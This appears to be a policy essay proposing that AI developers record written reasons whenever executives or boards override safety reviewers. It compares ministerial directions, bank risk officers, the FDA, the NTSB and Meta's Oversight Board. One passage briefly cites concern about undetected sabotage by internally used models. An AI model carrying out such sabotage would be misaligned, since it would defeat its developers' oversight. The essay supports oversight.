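The closest empirical evidence comes from central banking. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had been keeping transcripts of its meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares how members spoke before and after the change. It finds signs that members prepared better but also conformed more, and concludes that the better preparation probably mattered more. The study is only a rough guide to AI developers. A confidential statement of reasons should inhibit people less than a published transcript, but central bankers don't have stockholders who might sue them over what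 the record contains.

A thin record can also hurt directors. In *Marchand*, the court drew conclusions against Blue Bell's board from what its minutes left out. Renck describes a 2026 case, *NCP v. Odfjell*, in which directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a matter. The judge found that they had, because the matter was on the agenda and had its own slide, and the directors were unlikely to have skipped it in a two-day meeting. Directors who had considered the reviewers' objection would want the same kind of evidence.

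The 2025 amendment weakens this argument. Renck notes that stockholders could once readily obtain informal messages when the minutes differed greatly from a company's later account of a meeting. After *Dayforce*, a board can probably keep brief minutes without exposing its emails at the inspection stage, and a stockholder who learns little from the inspection may never reach discovery. A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that the safest minutes are accurate and complete enough to count as minutes, but not very informative. Fear of litigation alone therefore seems unlikely to make boards record their reasons candidly.

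A duty to record overrides would still probably reduce candour less than the objection suggests. Companies such as OpenAI already have their reviewers write down findings and recommendations, so reviewers have a reason to be guarded even without the duty. The duty would mainly add the decision-maker's reasons, which often don't exist in writing. Even a guarded explanation would commit the chief executive to a position that directors could question. If he writes that engineers have fixed a weakness, a director can ask the reviewers whether they agree.

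### Keeping dangerous details out of the public version

Some parts of an override record would be unsafe to publish even if nobody sued. If the reviewers defeated the biology model's safeguards with a series of prompts, publishing those prompts would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Trade secrets are a different concern, since revealing how a company trains its models mostly harms that company.

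A developer could address both problems by publishing a summary and keeping the full record, including the prompts and test data, confidential. The summary might read: "Reviewers advised against release because the safeguards against biological misuse were too weak. The chief executive approved a release to a limited group of customers, and the board committee agreed." Readers would learn what the override concerned and who was responsible, without learning how to misuse the model.

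SB 53 already treats frontier safety frameworks similarly, letting a company redact them if it explains why and keeps the full version. In stockholder inspections, Section 220 lets a company redact only passages that aren't specifically related to the stockholder's purpose, although it can also impose confidentiality. If the prompts were in a separate annex, the company could argue that someone investigating the directors' conduct doesn't need them. That argument would be harder to make about a sentence in which the reviewers called the safeguards inadequate.

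The company would also be tempted to describe embarrassing passages as dangerous. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". A summary written by the executives who overrode the reviewers wouldn't help much unless someone checked it against the full record. An external auditor could do this, and so could the reviewers, who would know at once if the summary had softened their advice.

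## What happened where other institutions had to give reasons for overriding advice?

British ministers, European banks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US Department of Transportation and Meta all operate under rules that require disagreements with advisers to be recorded in writing. The rules differ in who has to write the record and who can read it.

| System | What triggers the duty | Who writes | Who reads |
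|---|---|---|---|
| British ministerial directions | A senior official finds that a plan fails a spending standard, and the minister wants to go ahead | The official, then the minister | Parliamentary committees, the national auditor and the Treasury; normally the public too |
| European banking guidelines | The head of risk objects to a decision | Not specified | The bank's directors, and supervisors who ask |
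| FDA rules | Staff disagree about a product, or an outside committee gives advice | Reviewers and the managers who decide | Agency staff; the public for many approved drugs |
| US Transportation Department's duty to reply | Crash investigators make a recommendation | The Secretary of Transportation | The investigators, Congress and the public |
| Meta's replies to its Oversight Board | The board makes a recommendation | Meta | The public |

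It is easy to show that these systems produce records, and much harder to show that they improve decisions.

### British ministers and their officials

The top official in a British government department is also its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends money. The 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for spending. A plan must have legal authority and a budget (regularity), meet the standards of conduct that Parliament expects (propriety), offer value for money, and be something the department can carry out as planned (feasibility).

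If a plan fails one of these standards, the official first tries to change it. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and name the standard that the plan fails. The official must then follow the order "without further ado". The official also sends the request and the order to two parliamentary committees, the national auditor and the Treasury, and normally publishes them. If the matter has to stay confidential, the same recipients still get the papers, with an estimate of when they can be published.

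These letters are close to an override record, except that the rules don't require ministers to give reasons for their directions. Some ministers give them anyway. In 2015 the transport secretary required bidders for a rail franchise in northern England to invest in 120 new vehicles, although the Institute for Government's *One direction* notes that this was poor value under Treasury rules. He wrote that uncomfortable, low-quality trains did not fit the government's plans for the region's economy.

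A more awkward case arose in February 2026, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer removed Chris Wormald, the head of the civil service. McShane, in *'Value for money' row erupts over £260,000 payout*, described the argument over its cost to the taxpayer. The Cabinet Office (2026) published Little's request for a direction and the prime minister's direction, each with reasons. Little, in *Letter from Cat Little CB*, objected on grounds of propriety and value for money, but also told Starmer that he could consider the public interest in settling the matter and avoiding a distraction for the government. Suggesting this justification was fair to him, but it shows that an adviser who expects to be overruled can make the override easier to defend.

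### How often ministers give directions, and what the counts mean

| Period | Directions |
|---|---|
| Two decades to 2012 | 54 |
| 2011 to 2014 | None published |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |
| 6 July to 22 November 2024 | None published |
| 1990 to April 2024 | 104 in total |

The first figure comes from Civil Service World, which also found at least one direction in every election year, including five each in 1992 and 2010. The gap from 2011 to 2014 appears in the government's list, *Ministerial Directions*. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) gives the yearly counts for 2018 to 2020, and Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2024) includes the ministerial answer about 2024.

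The total averages about three a year across all of central government. It could be low because the system works. According to the Institute for Government (2021), ministers who hear that a plan is poor value or may not be feasible normally choose another option. Some former officials think that just mentioning a direction helps ministers concentrate. If so, the duty's main benefit is in plans that ministers changed or dropped, which a count of directions would not include.

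It could also be low because officials don't like to request directions. In 2016 the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* concluded that officials had weaker incentives to protect value for money than to satisfy ministers day to day, and appeared to lack the confidence to challenge them. The auditors pointed to expensive failures for which nobody had requested a direction, including FiReControl, an attempt to reorganise how the fire service handled emergency calls. Some officials feared that a request would look like a breakdown in their relationship with the minister. Safety reviewers at an AI company could easily have the same fear about their relationship with the chief executive.

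Both explanations are probably true of some departments. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how often officials objected, and nobody seems to have counted. According to Hansard (1999), an MP asked that year how many formal notes of dissent permanent secretaries had filed since 1979, and the prime minister replied that the government kept no central record except where a note had led to a direction. The published count may also be incomplete. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Treasury minister declined to say whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024.

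A high number of directions doesn't necessarily mean conflict, either. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, when officials had little time to check for waste. In 2017 the Treasury told departments to seek directions for some Brexit spending if they weren't sure that Parliament had authorised it (Johnstone, 2017, *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions*). Another official agreed with the government's decision to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces, but asked for a direction because he couldn't vouch for the decision's value or feasibility (Markson, 2025, *British Steel*).

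The British Steel case is a useful precedent for safety reviewers who can't rule out a danger. The British system makes a minister take responsibility for overriding an adviser who thinks a decision is wrong, and also for overriding one who can't give an assurance that it is right.

Prospect describes directions as also being a form of cover for civil servants, whose objections have normally become public since 2011. An official who stays quiet about a bad plan may have to defend it before a parliamentary committee. Officials therefore have a selfish reason to write honestly, and any duty to record disagreements depends on people having such a reason.

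The best-known case in which the record had consequences is the Pergau dam in Malaysia. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the official responsible for Britain's overseas aid budget, objected to paying for the dam because it was uneconomic, and ministers directed him to go ahead. The national auditor examined the project, a parliamentary committee questioned Lankester in public, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. The Treasury later adopted value for money as an explicit standard. Lankester's objection did not stop the decision, but it helped outsiders hold ministers to account for it.

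Another direction concerned the Garden Bridge, a planned Thames crossing in London. In 2016, despite complaints from the prime minister's office, the transport department's top official insisted on a direction before the government put more money at risk. The minister gave it. The bridge was never built, and the government lost the money.

### A bank's head of risk

Banks have a closer equivalent to a safety reviewer in the head of risk management, an employee who judges whether the bank's loans and investments could seriously damage it. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on Internal Governance* (2021), this person should be able to challenge decisions by managers and by the board, and the bank should formally document the grounds for any objection. A bank that lets its head of risk veto decisions made below board level should also define the veto's scope and how managers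 can appeal.

This can leave a record of the objection without the board's reasons for overriding it. A file could contain three pages on why the head of risk opposed a large property loan, followed only by a minute that the board had approved it. The directors should have a reason for their decision, but the guidelines don't specifically require them to reply in writing. The guidelines do make it hard for directors to claim later that nobody objected.

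EU banking law gives the head of risk some protection against retaliation. A bank can't remove the person from the post without the approval of the directors who supervise management, so the chief executive alone can't replace a head of risk who keeps giving unwelcome advice.

There seem to be no public figures on how often European banks override these objections, since the main outside readers of the records are supervisors, who keep them confidential. The nearest evidence on results comes from the United States. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the risk chief's rank and pay. Groups that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis took less extreme risk and had fewer bad loans during the crisis.

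This is encouraging, but it is evidence about the risk chief's standing in the company, not about recording reasons. Banks that are already careful may also be more likely to hire powerful risk chiefs, so the chiefs may not have caused the result. If the result does apply to AI developers, they might gain more from making the head of safety review hard to dismiss than from designing a better form for recording overrides.

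### Drug reviewers and the managers above them

The FDA has the most detailed rules on internal disagreement. Its regulations require the file on a significant decision to include the recommendations of the staff who worked on that decision, and to show any serious differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Employees can add a memo with their own views. For drug approvals, federal law also requires a summary that explains disagreements within the review team. A division or office director who disagrees with that summary has to write a separate review. Managers can't change a scientific review once the reviewer has finished it.

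The agency must publish these documents soon after it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, but the law doesn't require the same when it rejects a drug. The public therefore sees more about overrides that led to approval than about those that led to rejection.

The approval of eteplirsen in 2016 shows how much the rules can make public. Sarepta, a biotechnology company, had developed the drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys, and its main trial had only 12 patients. The FDA's reviewers thought the trial hadn't proved that the drug worked. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it. Ellis Unger, one of the senior officials she overruled, appealed within the agency. The commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand, and the FDA published the arguments on both sides.

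A reader can follow the dispute over how to measure a protein in the boys' muscles and how much benefit a small increase might bring. Woodcock had to answer specific objections, which is more useful than just stating that she had considered them. The rules exposed the disagreement but gave the reviewers no more power over the decision, and she still approved the drug.

Researchers have counted how often the FDA departs from the advice of its advisory committees, panels of outside experts that vote on difficult applications, but not how often FDA managers overrule their own staff in this way. Federal law requires the FDA to document the reasons for its final decision after a committee gives advice.

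Two studies give different impressions of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats its advisory committees' recommendations. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA disagreed with about 22% of recommendations from 2008 to 2015. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency agreed with its committees in about 88% of cases from 2010 to 2021. It approved about 97% of the drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed.

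The first study suggests that most FDA overrides favour caution, and the second suggests the opposite. The studies cover different years and sets of votes, and may treat later approvals differently. For example, the FDA might reject a drug soon after a favourable vote, then approve it two years later when the company has more data. The first decision would count as a cautious override and the final outcome as agreement. Anyone counting overrides at an AI developer would need to decide in advance whether a three-month delay followed by a release counts as following the advice.

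We can't tell from either percentage whether the FDA was right to disagree. The agency also tends to send its harder cases to committees, so these rates probably overstate how often it would reject expert advice across all its decisions.

### Answering crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American aircraft and train crashes and other serious transport accidents. It recommends changes but can't impose them. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary has to state whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, and include a timetable for any promised action and detailed reasons for any refusal. The law also requires the department to make its replies public.

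The NTSB then judges the reply. It can close a recommendation after acceptable action, or leave it open and mark the response unacceptable, so the department doesn't decide alone whether its answer was good enough. The NTSB has long reported that recipients act on roughly four in five of its recommendations, but that figure includes states and companies as well as the department. Some recipients would have made the changes anyway after a fatal crash.

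An agency can have strong reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The NTSB wanted infants on aircraft to travel in safety seats instead of on an adult's lap. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, declined to require this. It argued that families who had to buy another ticket would drive instead, and that more children would die on the roads than the seats would save in the air. The NTSB disagreed, but because the FAA had given its reasons, the dispute was now about how many families would drive and how dangerous the roads were, and other people could check both.

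Organizations that have to answer safety advice can still be slow to act on it. The NTSB had called since about 1970 for systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Decades of correspondence left a clear record of the warnings, but it took a law to get the systems installed. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

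### Meta's replies to its Oversight Board

Meta is the only private company among the five that has to give its reasons in public, and it took on the duty voluntarily. Outsiders on its Oversight Board review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether to remove or restore a particular post. It can reject the board's recommendations about broader policies, but it has to reply to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

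*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the board, so they have a reason to present it as successful, though they also describe it as far from perfect.

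The figure combines recommendations that Meta followed completely with those from which it took only one element. The board also tracks whether Meta has published evidence that it did what it promised, and for some recommendations Meta has reported progress that outsiders can't confirm. The same problem could arise with an AI developer's promise to "strengthen monitoring after release", which looks good in an override record but may have led to very little six months later.

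Meta sometimes refuses its Oversight Board's recommendations. In 2023 the board recommended suspending the accounts of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, after he threatened political opponents with violence in a video. Meta removed the video, as the board's decision required, but declined to suspend the accounts and explained why. Critics could compare that explanation with Meta's published rules on public figures.

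The duty covers only advice that the board has given. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen some of its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. Because the board had made no recommendation on them beforehand, Meta had no advice to respond to. Executives at an AI developer could likewise avoid a duty to record overrides by acting before safety reviewers have given advice.

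### Explanations that turn into stock phrases

Stock exchanges have tried a similar approach with corporate governance. Under a "comply or explain" code, a listed company either follows each provision, such as having enough independent directors, or explains publicly why it doesn't. Britain has used such codes since the early 1990s.

Many companies have given poor explanations for departing from governance codes. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that more than 60% of the explanations it examined across Europe were inadequate. A typical weak explanation could apply to any company at any time, such as "the board considers its present arrangements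 appropriate for the company".

Investors could in theory punish a bad explanation by selling their shares or voting against directors, but they often don't while profits are good. Regulators have generally checked that an explanation exists and left investors to judge its quality, so nobody has both the job of rejecting bad explanations and a strong reason to do it.

The good explanations do seem to be informative, though. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons performed better than the others, including those that complied fully. The explanations probably didn't cause this. Well-run companies may be better at knowing when a rule doesn't suit them. But the finding is a good argument against treating every override as a failure, since sensible directors could feel pressure to follow bad advice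 to avoid writing an explanation.

### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

None of these duties was introduced as an experiment, so researchers can't compare British departments that require directions with similar departments that don't, or the FDA with a similar agency that keeps its disagreements private. Laboratory studies are the best evidence on whether a duty to give reasons changes how people think, because they can randomly assign people to justify their decisions or not. But these studies don't reproduce the financial stakes and office politics of a real company.

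In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and found that having to justify a judgement can make people more careful and self-critical, but only in certain conditions. Before making up their minds, people need to know that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. They also must not know the audience's views, because people who know what an audience wants tend to move towards its opinion.

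The timing of an override record is particularly important. In an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), people who had already committed themselves to a view defended it more rigidly when they had to explain it. A chief executive who chooses a launch date in March and in May writes down his reasons for rejecting the reviewers' advice is in much the same position. Doing so might even make him more confident in a bad decision, because he has now put his name to arguments for it.

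Decisions also depend on what people are accountable for. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) asked participants to decide whether to put more money into a disappointing product. Those who expected to answer for how they made the decision were less likely to keep investing than those who expected to answer for the results.

A larger study complicates that finding. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who were accountable in some way did better than those who weren't. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable only for their reasoning, but accountability for reasoning helped people share knowledge.

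The tournament is probably more relevant than a single business exercise to repeated decisions about AI models, because the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. It suggests that a company should later check its override records against what happened. But the forecasters got clear answers within months, while a company may release dangerous models many times before one causes a disaster. Directors who judged overrides only by their results could easily conclude from a run of good luck that the overrides were sound.

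### What a private board could copy

A board can adopt several of these features without government action. It can give its reviewers the right to demand a written decision, forbid managers to edit a finished review, set a deadline for replies, and require its own consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety review. It can also let the reviewers mark a reply as inadequate, as the NTSB does. These are all ordinary matters for a company policy or a committee's charter.

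Britain has adapted directions for organisations with boards, and guidance from HM Treasury (2023) refers to a "ministerial (or board) direction". Some public bodies are charities or companies whose directors owe duties to the organisation itself, and their senior official usually sits on the board. If the board considers a plan that breaches the standards, the official follows a procedure similar to the one in government departments. HM Treasury also requires officials to vote against any proposal that appears to conflict with their personal responsibilities, not just abstain. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for a safety chief who is also a director.

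Those public bodies still answer to Parliament, though, and this is the hardest feature to copy. When a British official writes an honest objection, both the official and the minister know that an auditor and two committees will receive it, and that MPs may ask about it in public. The Transportation Department has to deal with Congress, and a bank has a supervisor that can demand changes. At a private company, the record may reach only a few directors who were already inclined to approve the release.

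Meta's example shows that a company can voluntarily create an outside reader, but much depends on the details. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies with funding that the company can't withdraw, and members on fixed terms whom it can remove only for good cause. The company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations. They argue that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short because its governing agreement isn't public and its trustees serve one-year terms. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026), another member of Meta's Oversight Board, also draws on her experience there to consider what effective oversight of AI would require.

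An outside body usually hears about a problem late. Lawfare argues that independent safety functions have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, and that companies also need safeguards within their teams, such as protection from removal. The older systems support that view. Lankester, Unger and the banks' heads of risk all worked inside the organisations whose decisions they challenged, and knew about the plans early enough to object. Each could also object formally without a superior's permission.

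## How would a duty to record overrides work at an AI developer?

A developer could adopt this duty as company policy or put it in the charter of its board safety committee. In the closest existing proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to write a record before every consequential decision. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and eventually what happened. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning.

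The rule below takes its basic form from that proposal and several details from older systems, such as British ministerial directions. The combination is new. Its deadlines and numbers are suggestions, and no developer seems to have tried them.

### What triggers a record

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the duty to cover a wide range of decisions because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A wide rule would have covered the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, where there was no known override. But staff who have to write 300 records a year will soon start copying the previous one.

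Keeping two kinds of record would take less work. Staff make a one-line log entry whenever a model moves to a new stage, and someone writes a full override record only when the decision departs from the reviewers' advice.

| Decision | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with starting a large training run, using a model internally or releasing it | A log entry |
| An executive or the board goes ahead against their advice, or accepts only some of their conditions | An override record, before the decision takes effect |
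| An executive goes ahead before the reviewers have reported | An override record that explains why the decision could not wait |
| An executive or the board delays a model that the reviewers cleared | A short override record within a week |
| The company changes or waives a limit while a model it could affect is in training or testing | An override record with the model's results under both limits |

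The third row removes the incentive to act before any advice exists. When reviewers "cannot rule out" a danger, as with OpenAI's Astra, the safest rule is to treat that finding as advice against proceeding unless the reviewers state otherwise. This will produce some unnecessary records, since cautious reviewers can say the same about almost any capable model.

There is a case for applying the duty to internal use as well as public releases, although covering only releases would be simpler. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that undetected errors or sabotage in a model's work could spread into later models or compromise the company's systems. Internal use is harder to define than a release because an engineer can give a model new permissions at any time. One workable threshold is whether a model can change production or training systems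 without a person approving each change.

### Who signs, and what they write

The person who made the decision signs the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on an identifiable person rather than a committee or a job title, so that it is clear who is responsible, but they don't want that person blamed for a whole institution's failure. Directors act collectively, so when a board committee decides, the record should list each member's vote. If the chief executive delegates the decision, both should sign so that the delegate doesn't become a convenient person to blame.

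A named signatory may ask a lawyer to draft the reasons, which the company can discourage but not prevent.

The reviewers write the first part of the record, which sets out their advice, the evidence and how confident they are. Nobody else may edit that part. The decision-maker then writes what the company will do, answers each objection, lists any conditions, and describes what evidence would change the decision. A decision-maker who can't think of any such evidence probably hasn't considered the objections seriously. Two pages should be enough for most cases, with dangerous technical details in an annex.

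### Deadlines and dissent

The company has to record its reasons for an override before it acts, because people tend to defend decisions they have already committed to. Requiring the record before a launch may delay it by a day or two. That is short compared with the months spent training the model, though executives will mind the delay more if a competitor has just released something.

After reading the reasons, any reviewer should have two working days to attach a dissent. The reviewers don't have to agree before the release goes ahead, and they get only one reply, because otherwise the two sides could argue indefinitely.

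Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names out of the public summary so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. This protects them less inside the company, where the chief executive can probably guess who objected if only six people reviewed the biology model.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, reviewers who are afraid to speak won't write candid dissents. The board safety committee should therefore have to approve any dismissal, demotion or pay cut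 that a reviewer faces within a year of dissenting. This might protect a poorly performing employee for some months, but that seems acceptable.

### Who receives the record

The board safety committee should receive the full record before the decision takes effect, rather than with the next quarterly papers. If the company has an outside assessor, the assessor should also be able to read it. The company could publish a yearly count of overrides with a short summary of each.

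Whether a regulator should receive a copy is harder to decide. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers could privately share information about internal models with officials in California and New York at little extra cost, because they would probably have to prepare it for the EU's AI Office anyway. Copying an override record would also cost little, but the developer's lawyers would worry much more about giving a government written proof that the company's own reviewers had objected. A reasonable compromise is to send the regulator a yearly count of overrides, and the full records on request.

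### Expiry and missing records

An override should apply to one version of a model and one kind of use, and should lapse after 90 days unless the decision-maker renews it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from the way people come to accept departures from a standard when earlier ones did no visible harm. An expiry date forces someone to reconsider the override. Customers will be using the model by then, so the company will nearly always renew. The decision-maker should therefore state in the renewal whether the company met the original conditions. The company should keep the record for at least five years.

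If nobody records an override, the company could punish the person responsible afterwards or treat the override as void. The second approach is stronger and fairly easy to enforce. Engineers would need the record's reference number before releasing a model, much as many software companies already require approval before new code goes live. This rule should apply only to decisions that add risk, so that a company never has to restart a paused model because a record is missing.

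An executive determined to launch could still order the engineers to ignore the rule. The committee would then have to decide within a few days whether to withdraw the model and whether the executive should lose pay or authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a record only makes people answerable, and write that "the name is decoration" unless the record can lead to a correction or a penalty.

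### Emergencies and small updates

In an emergency, people should be able to stop a model before explaining why. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project with a board established by Congress, would let any staff member trigger an initial halt through one contact person. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A private developer could copy this arrangement without much difficulty.

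Sometimes the company needs to release something quickly, for example when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a public model and reviewers haven't finished testing the engineers' fix. The executive could telephone one member of the board safety committee, release the fix and write the record within 24 hours. The decision would lapse after 72 hours unless the committee confirmed it. A competitor's launch wouldn't count as an emergency, although executives will be tempted to treat it as one.

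This depends on the committee being able to act quickly, so one director should always be on call. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses panels that advise AI companies, but its warning also applies to boards of directors. A group that needs too many members present may be unable to decide anything, and one that can hold special meetings only at the company's request can't respond properly to an emergency.

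Companies also update models too often to review every change in full. Reviewers could agree in advance that an update needs only a log entry if it does not change the safeguards and keeps test scores within a set range. They should compare each update with the last version they fully examined. If they compare it only with the previous update, ten updates that each raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points will raise it by one point without anyone noticing. Testers with vague doubts, like those about GPT-4o, could add a short note to the log without blocking the update.

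### A worked case

In this invented case, a developer's framework lets the safeguards on its biology model fail in no more than 1% of testers' attempts to get dangerous help. The framework also lets the board safety committee approve exceptions. Without that clause, a release above the limit would breach the framework, and probably California law, however well the override was recorded.

Testers make 400 attempts and the safeguards fail in 12 of them, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true failure rate, runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so even its lower end is above the limit. If the true rate were 1%, testers would expect about four failures, and fewer than one in 1,000 such tests would produce 12 or more, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The calculations assume that the attempts were independent, and the range should be wider if testers kept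 repeating the same trick.

The reviewers advise a six-week delay to strengthen the safeguards. The committee instead approves a restricted release. A bad record might read:

> The committee considered feedback from the safety team. Testing showed strong performance, with safeguards effective in 97% of attempts. Given the small sample and the competitive environment, the committee was comfortable with a limited release. Management will continue to monitor the situation.

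A better one might read:

> **Advice (written by the review team):** We advise a six-week delay because the safeguards failed in 12 of 400 attempts, against a limit of 1%. We do not think chance explains the result. **Decision:** On 4 March the committee voted 2 to 1 to release the model to 40 research organisations that staff have vetted. Mr Holt and Ms Brandt voted in favour, and Ms Carey against. **Reasons:** The model exceeds our limit, but we set that limit for public access, where an attacker can keep trying. Here, staff will suspend any account after two blocked requests for dangerous help. Engineers believe they have fixed the method behind nine of the failures, but we have not relied on the fix because the review team has not tested it. **Conditions:** We will not widen access until the safeguards fail in no more than 10 of 2,000 new attempts. We will withdraw the model if account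 monitoring stops working for more than a day, or if any customer obtains dangerous help. This approval ends on 2 June. **Dissent (written by the review team):** These organisations have about 3,000 users, and someone with stolen passwords could move from one account to another. We would require hardware security keys before release.

In the bad record, the committee describes a failed test as a success. It leaves out the limit and the advice to delay, and blames the result on a small sample, although the sample was large enough to show a problem. Nobody could later check whether the committee had been right to feel "comfortable". At OpenAI, the reference to competition might also lead people to question whether the directors had considered only the mission.

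The better record contains an argument that someone can test. At a 3% failure rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts succeeds about 78% of the time. At the permitted 1%, the same attacker still succeeds about 40% of the time. An account holder who can make only two attempts succeeds about 6% of the time, even at the 3% failure rate. Restricting attempts could therefore reduce the danger more than lowering the failure rate to 1% would, which gives the committee a serious reason to disagree with its reviewers.

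The reviewers' answer also deserves weight, because the argument fails if an attacker can use many accounts. A director reading both would probably ask how much the security keys cost and how soon staff could issue them. The condition for wider access is also strict enough to be a meaningful test. Ten failures in 2,000 attempts is 0.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 0.3% to 0.9%, all of which is below the limit.

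The committee could still be wrong, but by June it will have to review what happened and either justify its decision again or let it lapse.

### Ways around the rule

An executive can avoid writing override records by making sure that reviewers never object, and can do this without threatening anyone. A manager might suggest changing "we advise a delay" to "we advise continued attention", and a reviewer who hopes for promotion might agree.

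One remedy is to have every reviewer write down a view privately before the group meets. Another is to require the strongest argument against proceeding in every review, including favourable ones, so that criticism becomes routine. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies publish how many decisions they recorded, how many someone challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many they stopped. They think the number that changed is the most informative. A company that reported 60 reviews and no challenges in a year would need to explain why. Figures checked by an outsider would also meet the standard of "externally verifiable behavior" that Christiano has proposed for AI developers. These measures will not remove an ambitious reviewer's incentive to please the chief executive.

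A company can also avoid an override by loosening its limit in advance. If the developer in the worked case had raised its limit to 4% in February, the model would have passed in March without an override. The table's last trigger should catch most such changes, because a leading developer nearly always has a model in training or testing. The record should show which recent decisions would have come out differently under the new limit, and the old limit should still apply to any model already in testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar comparison with medical trials, where researchers write down beforehand what will count as success. A developer that finds its limit is badly designed would have to keep it for one more model or write an override record, which isn't much of a burden.

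The rule is less effective when directors want the same thing as management, because they may accept any reason the chief executive gives them. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring. The restructuring agreements require directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each. This training may help them recognise a conflict, but it won't remove it. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when those duties have conflicted, what the directors decided, and whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers.

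At least one director without a seat on the business's board should therefore have to write a separate opinion on each override. The record should also go to someone outside the board. At OpenAI this could be the attorneys general, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Where founders control the votes, a record won't prevent them from replacing directors who disagree with them.

Part-time directors without staff are a more practical problem. Schuett and colleagues think such directors need an independent ally inside the company, and suggest that internal auditors could play this role, with an ethics board as an extra check. Without such an ally, sending busy directors more documents could make matters worse.

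The committee should have one or two analysts whom only it can hire or dismiss. Every month they would compare the log with the models the company had trained, used and released, and report anything missing from the log. Two salaries are a trivial expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Without these analysts, recording overrides will probably become a formality.

### Giving a committee or the reviewers a veto

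Unlike a veto, a duty to record overrides doesn't change who makes the decision. In December 2023 OpenAI said its board could hold back a model that the company's leaders had judged safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Under an agreement with California, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* goes further and recommends that safety organisations have the authority to delay or halt deployment, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to override them. But reviewers can make mistakes, and if nobody could correct them, a badly designed test might delay a useful product for months. A sensible compromise would let reviewers block a release and allow only the board to overrule them, with an override record each time.

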